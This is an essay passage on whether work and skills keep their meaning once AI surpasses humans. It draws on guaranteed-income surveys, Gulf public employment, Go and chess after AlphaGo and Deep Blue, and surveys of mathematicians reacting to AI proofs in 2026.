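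Jacobs also asked workers how large a guaranteed income they would need before they quit. A small majority would quit for 80 percent of their present pay, and about three-quarters would for 100 percent. One in five would refuse even 120 percent. Low earners refused about as often as high earners. Those who valued the job for its own sake refused most often, at 23 percent, compared with 14 percent of those who worked mainly for the pay. Expected pay rises probably don't explain much of this, because workers under 30, who can expect the largest rises, asked for the least.

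These answers seem hard to reconcile with the behavior of lottery winners, more than 85 percent of whom kept working. This may partly be because people are quicker to say they would quit than to actually do it. But lottery winners could also keep both the prize and their salary, whereas workers in Jacobs's survey had to give up their job to get the guaranteed income. Anyone who turned down 100 percent of their salary was therefore in effect choosing to work for nothing, and a quarter of workers still chose the job. A universal high income would be more like the lottery prize, since people could keep it and work as well, if they could find jobs.

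Many of the people who would quit don't plan to be idle. If they lost their job and received a basic income, 57 percent of those who valued work for its own sake said they would volunteer or care for others, and 55 percent of those who cared about status said they would look for other paid work or start a business. Among people who worked mainly for the money, 79 percent chose leisure or travel. Defenders can reasonably argue that the end of work would free this last group. The critics' best example is the one in five who refuse 120 percent, since losing their jobs to machines would put them in the same position as people forced to retire.

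If most workers would give up their own job for an income equal to their present pay, some of the 67 percent who said in the poll that people need jobs must think other people need them more than they do themselves. Others may have meant that people need some kind of work, not necessarily their current job.

In Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* (2026), 54 percent of Americans surveyed wanted the government to make sure there were new jobs for workers who lost theirs to AI, and 17 percent wanted it to give people money directly. But the question described the jobs as "good-paying" and the money as meeting basic needs, so respondents were not choosing between a job and a universal high income.

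ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) calls that report a messaging document for the Democratic Party because it ends by identifying which arguments about AI win the party support. The criticism doesn't apply to the earlier poll with the 67 percent figure, but it is a reason to look closely at the same firm's wording. Jacobs also has a possible conflict of interest, since Google DeepMind employs him and supported his survey, but his main conclusion is awkward for an AI company. He thinks a basic income may be necessary if AI takes many jobs, but might not make up for what workers lose. Chan and colleagues reach a similar conclusion.

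### Whole countries, and what no study covers

Citizens of the Gulf states have come closer than most people to living on wealth that others produce. Much of that wealth came from oil, and foreigners did most of the work in private companies. In 2001 the state employed more than 60 percent of working citizens in most of these countries, and about 90 percent in the United Arab Emirates. These government jobs were secure and well paid, with light workloads. Across Arab countries, public employees report being happier and more satisfied than private-sector employees. Many young people in the Gulf have preferred to stay unemployed until a government job opened up.

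That suggests a whole society can be fairly content when much of its work isn't strictly necessary, though the good pay may explain a large part of the contentment. Later events give more support to Klein. After the oil price crashed in 2014, governments had to economise, and when people objected to cuts in subsidies on necessities, the authorities often responded with more repression.

Marriage is a smaller example of the same danger. American research finds that having a job makes it easier for a woman to leave a marriage if she is unhappy in it, but makes no difference if she is happy. When women divorce after 50, their standard of living falls by 45 percent on average, compared with 21 percent for men. Many of these women gave up years of earnings to raise children. A wife without an income of her own may be as satisfied as anyone while the marriage is good, so a survey of her well-being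 in those years wouldn't show how vulnerable she was.

None of these people faced deep redundancy. The government clerk in Abu Dhabi still had children to bring up, and a lottery winner who kept her job still had an employer who wanted her there. So no study can show directly how people would fare in a post-instrumental world.

Volunteering does people more good when they feel appreciated for it, which suggests that the activity alone isn't enough. Hussam and colleagues point out that the refugees could have organised something like the counting job for themselves, at no cost, and hadn't. They seem to have valued the job because someone else wanted it done and would pay them for it. If that is typical, many people will find it harder than Suits or Bostrom hoped to set themselves a goal and care about reaching it. But 78 percent of these refugees were depressed when the study began, and all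 of them had lost their homes. People in that state rarely take up a new hobby, so a rich and healthy population might well do better.

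## Whether a skill keeps its point once machines surpass it

Few of the people in those studies had seen a machine surpass them at what they did best. Chess players have lived with this since 1997, Go players since 2016 and mathematicians since about the middle of 2026. Their experience tests the fear that a skill stops being worth having once nobody needs a human to use it. It doesn't test the rest of the fear of a post-instrumental world, because they all still have families and neighbours who need them.

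### Chess and Go

IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997. Kasparov went on playing at the top of the human rankings for eight more years, and chess later became far more popular. Chess.com, the largest online chess site, passed 100 million registered members in December 2022. Many of those accounts are idle, and the pandemic and a television drama about a chess prodigy brought in a lot of the newcomers. But they took up the game even though a program on a phone could already beat the world champion. Far more people also watch a human world championship than watch chess programs play each other online, although the programs play at a level no human can reach.

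In Go, two players compete for territory by placing stones on a board. In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, an 18-time world champion, four games to one. More than 200 million people watched, according to The Star's *Defeated by AI, a legend in the board game Go warns* (2024).

Go has done less well than chess since then, at least in Japan. A post in *Go World News*, a thread on a players' forum, puts the number of Japanese players at 1.2 million and falling. A committee of the Nihon Ki-in (2025), Japan's Go association, warned that continuing deficits would eventually leave the association short of working capital. But AI probably isn't the main cause of the decline, because Japan had roughly ten million players in the early 1980s and lost most of them before AlphaGo existed.

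The professional Go players who remain play better than their predecessors. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, examined 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They used KataGo, a program far stronger than any human, to compare the player's chance of winning after each move with the chance after the best move KataGo could find. The quality of play improved little for 66 years, then rose sharply once players could study programs like KataGo.

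Memorising the machine's moves can't explain all of the players' improvement. About 60 percent of their moves differed from KataGo's choice, and those moves got better too. So did moves after the twentieth, by which point nearly every game differs from all earlier ones. Players also departed from familiar sequences sooner. Before AlphaGo, moves that broke from earlier games were on average worse than other moves, but afterwards that gap shrank by about 85 percent.

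Some players gained more than others. *How does artificial intelligence improve human decision-making?* (2025), an analysis of 749,190 professional moves, found fewer and smaller errors, with young players improving the most. Lee thinks the strongest professionals have made the best use of AI and pulled further ahead of the rest, according to Seoul Shinmun (2026).

People will even pay to see a human play a machine that everyone knows is better. In the summer of 2026 Shin Jinseo, the world's best Go player, played a three-game match against the program KataGo for prize money and a car. He started each game with an advantage worth about 18 points. The Go teacher Nate Morse tells Lantz in *go lives* that professionals with that advantage usually lose nine in ten games against a top program. Shin won two of the three, the last by 11.5 points, although KataGo was probably not playing as aggressively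 as it could have. Two rich fans paid for the match and hope to hold one every year.

### Why Lee Sedol stopped

When Lee retired in 2019, at 36, he said that even if he became number one, there was "an entity that cannot be defeated" (CNN, 2019). That sounds like a complaint about rank, and Amodei's remark about cycling up a mountain would be a fair reply.

His later explanations are harder to answer. In August 2026 he told Financial News, a South Korean newspaper, that he had learned Go as an art, which should have no correct answers, and that AI had turned studying it into working from an answer sheet. He had wanted to advance the game and inspire others with a new way to play. He couldn't see how to do that while struggling to understand and follow a machine, so being a professional lost its meaning for him. In *Lee Sedol*, an interview in The Asia Business Daily, he said AI had made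 him question whether what he had been doing was that valuable.

The Star reports that Lee's older brother, also a professional, has kept playing and trains with AI like everyone else. Both brothers faced the same machines, so Lee's retirement must have had something to do with what he personally wanted from the game. A Santa Fe Institute talk abstract describes five centuries of Go masters building on one another's understanding of strategy. The masters were doing research as well as competing, and AlphaGo spoiled mainly the research for Lee.

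The finding that professionals now play more inventively only partly addresses Lee's concern. He wanted to be the person others learned from, but these professionals are exploring a game that a program already plays better than they do.

He has since become more hopeful. In March 2026 he said that each move carries a player's personality and emotions, and that "the human game can continue", according to The Korea Herald's *Lee Se-dol returns to build with AI, not battle it*. He was speaking at an AI company's promotional event, which is a reason for some caution. He has written books, designed board games and taught at a university, but he told Financial News that he is still looking for his main occupation.

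### Mathematics in 2026

As late as February, Martin Hairer, who won the Fields Medal in 2014, thought mathematics was "quite 'safe'" because he hadn't seen AI produce a genuinely new idea. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, quoted him and agreed, but warned that this could change quickly.

In May an OpenAI model disproved a famous conjecture by Paul Erdős about how often points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In July Anthropic's Claude Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an old problem in algebra. In September about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and carries a million-dollar prize. The 700 manuscripts that Klein described followed on October 6.

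Most of the mathematicians who commented publicly had secure jobs, but *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) reports the views of 268 people who mostly didn't. About 85 percent were graduate students and the rest postdocs, from nearly 60 institutions, mainly in the United States. Of these, 69.9 percent said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics over the previous couple of months. Aaj Tak, a Hindi news outlet, reports that only 9 percent had become more likely to stay, 76.3 percent thought AI would make it harder to get a permanent university post, and 76.5 percent felt less motivated to do research.

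The survey ran from September 17 to October 8, so almost everyone answered after the Navier–Stokes result but before the 700 manuscripts. It spread through departmental mailing lists, group chats and word of mouth, which may have attracted people with strong feelings, and Brandenberger and colleagues call it an informal temperature check. "Less likely" could mean a fall from 90 percent to only 85. The survey measured how people saw their prospects in one very unusual month, not how many will leave, although The Algorithmic Bridge's *New Survey* treats the result as a sign that the discipline is dying.

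### Losing the career and losing the meaning

A student may expect to leave mathematics because universities will stop hiring, even if she loves the work as much as ever. Many of the written answers are about this. One respondent imagined an administrator deciding whether to give a professor a postdoc or some AI use at a twentieth of the price. Others had become afraid to discuss unfinished work, in case somebody used AI to finish it first. A secure income would remove much of this fear, because the fear comes from a system that gives jobs to whoever publishes first.

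The fall in motivation is closer to a loss of meaning, but people also lose motivation when their job prospects worsen. The written answers help separate the two. One respondent spent two weeks on a technical proof that turned out to be wrong, and AI immediately found a much shorter one. The respondent was upset and has stopped doing such proofs by hand. Another was excited when AI solved several questions they cared about, but missed the struggle. A third compared an AI proof to a bridge between two peaks that you can cross, trusting every plank, without knowing why it had to be there, because you have never touched the rock in the valley.

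Other respondents seem to have lost little. One had enjoyed pushing the frontier forward but said this was never the main point: "I just wanted to know". Another thought it inconsistent to believe that mathematics is beautiful in itself and then give it up because a machine does it better.

Tenured professors are a better test of whether meaning has been lost, since they are unlikely to lose their jobs soon. Bigganchinta, a Bengali science magazine, reports that Hugo Duminil-Copin, who won a Fields Medal in 2022, wept so loudly after the October release that he woke his daughter. He said his field had been destroyed. Steven Strogatz of Cornell also cried while discussing AI's recent successes. He is sometimes thrilled by what AI might do. At other times he grieves, because mathematicians had been able to think of themselves as people who discover things and give them to the world, and a universal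 high income would not restore that.

But other established mathematicians feel differently. In *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, Baker (2026) calls AI "a fantastic tool" for someone at his career stage, and he has used it to prove new theorems. He also wants mathematicians to work out how to protect what matters in the field before AI irreversibly destroys it. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* draws on interviews with more than 20 people at a congress in Philadelphia in July. Many were optimistic about their own work, at least for the near future. Even those who thought AI might surpass them at everything said that solving open problems was only one of the field's goals. The interviews took place before the Navier–Stokes result, and some may have changed their minds since.

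Mathematicians most often name understanding as their goal. In September, 25 leading mathematicians wrote in a letter quoted in Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians* that solving problems is only "a tool and proxy" for understanding. Etingof (2026), who teaches at MIT, similarly advises students to use AI to learn more mathematics, and to follow the mathematics in anything they discuss with it. If they are right, a machine that proves a theorem gives people something new to understand.

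One of the young mathematicians doubted that anybody would fund people to explain machine proofs on a large scale, and suspected that the idea came mostly from people who already had tenure. Another expected that even if a machine could answer every question, humanity would end up understanding less mathematics, because there would be fewer funded places to study it.

### Contests and results

Chess players want to beat each other under the rules, and a stronger program doesn't spoil that contest, just as a motorbike doesn't spoil a footrace. In Suits's terms, a chess program is now one of the more efficient means of winning that the rules forbid, so tournament officials search players for phones.

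A scientist looking for a treatment for Huntington's disease wants the treatment. If a machine finds it first, she has no reason to keep looking, and it would be odd to give her a handicap and let her try again.

Whether an activity keeps its point can depend on what someone wants from it. Speedrunners try to finish a video game as fast as possible. Some play live, while others use software to work out the best sequence of button presses in advance. Zhou watched a friend who had never run *Pokémon Blue* spend a couple of days prompting Claude and set the world record for software-assisted runs. Anyone who had spent months looking for that sequence lost much of their reason to continue, while those who race live lost nothing.

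A machine's proof is enough for a mathematician who only wants to know whether a theorem is true. If she wants to understand why it is true, she still has to do that herself, at least until the brain editing that Bostrom imagines becomes possible. If she enjoys the struggle, she can refuse to look at the answer, as people do with crosswords. But Strogatz, unlike people who solve crosswords, thought he was adding to human knowledge. Lederman may be right that being first has no value in itself, but Strogatz would also miss having something to contribute.

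A contest can survive even if few people make a living from it. Professional players live on prizes, sponsors and teaching, and audiences mostly want to see the few at the top. Hardly anyone would pay to watch a mathematician work, so mathematics could last as a pastime but almost disappear as a profession. With a universal high income, that might suit the respondent who would be extremely excited about AI if jobs, funding and the environment were not a concern.

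### Teaching, caring and art

Part of the point of teaching is that the pupil learns something. One respondent to the survey already finds AI about as helpful in research as their advisor, if not more so. But another was alarmed that when students asked for a human mentor, professors referred them to AI. A third owed their first paper to an older student who needed someone to do a simple but tedious calculation. AI could easily do that calculation now, but doing it also gave the respondent a mentor who helped throughout the PhD. A teacher can therefore still matter to a pupil after a machine has become better at explaining. But this mentor was also preparing someone for a profession, and it is less clear what the two would work towards if the profession were gone.

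In caring for someone, it is easier to separate the tasks where only the result matters from those where it matters who does them. A man whose father mixes up his pills should let a machine sort them if it makes fewer mistakes, because the point is for his father to take the right ones. But his visits still have a point however good the machine is, because his father wants to see his son. A machine could more easily replace a paid carer the father hardly knows, unless the father simply prefers a human being.

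Whether art keeps its point once machines surpass it depends on what people want it for. In the mid-nineteenth century, photography took most of the trade in miniature portraits because customers wanted a likeness, but people didn't stop painting. A company that needs a picture for a cereal box will likewise take whatever works. But someone reading a friend's poem wants to know how the friend sees things, and a better poem by a machine wouldn't tell her.

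Lee had also thought of Go as an expression of the player's personality, and still gave it up. He told the New York Times, in the interview The Star reprinted, that people used to be in awe of creativity and originality, but that much of that awe had disappeared since AI came. Artists can keep working without it, but some, like Lee, will find they needed it.
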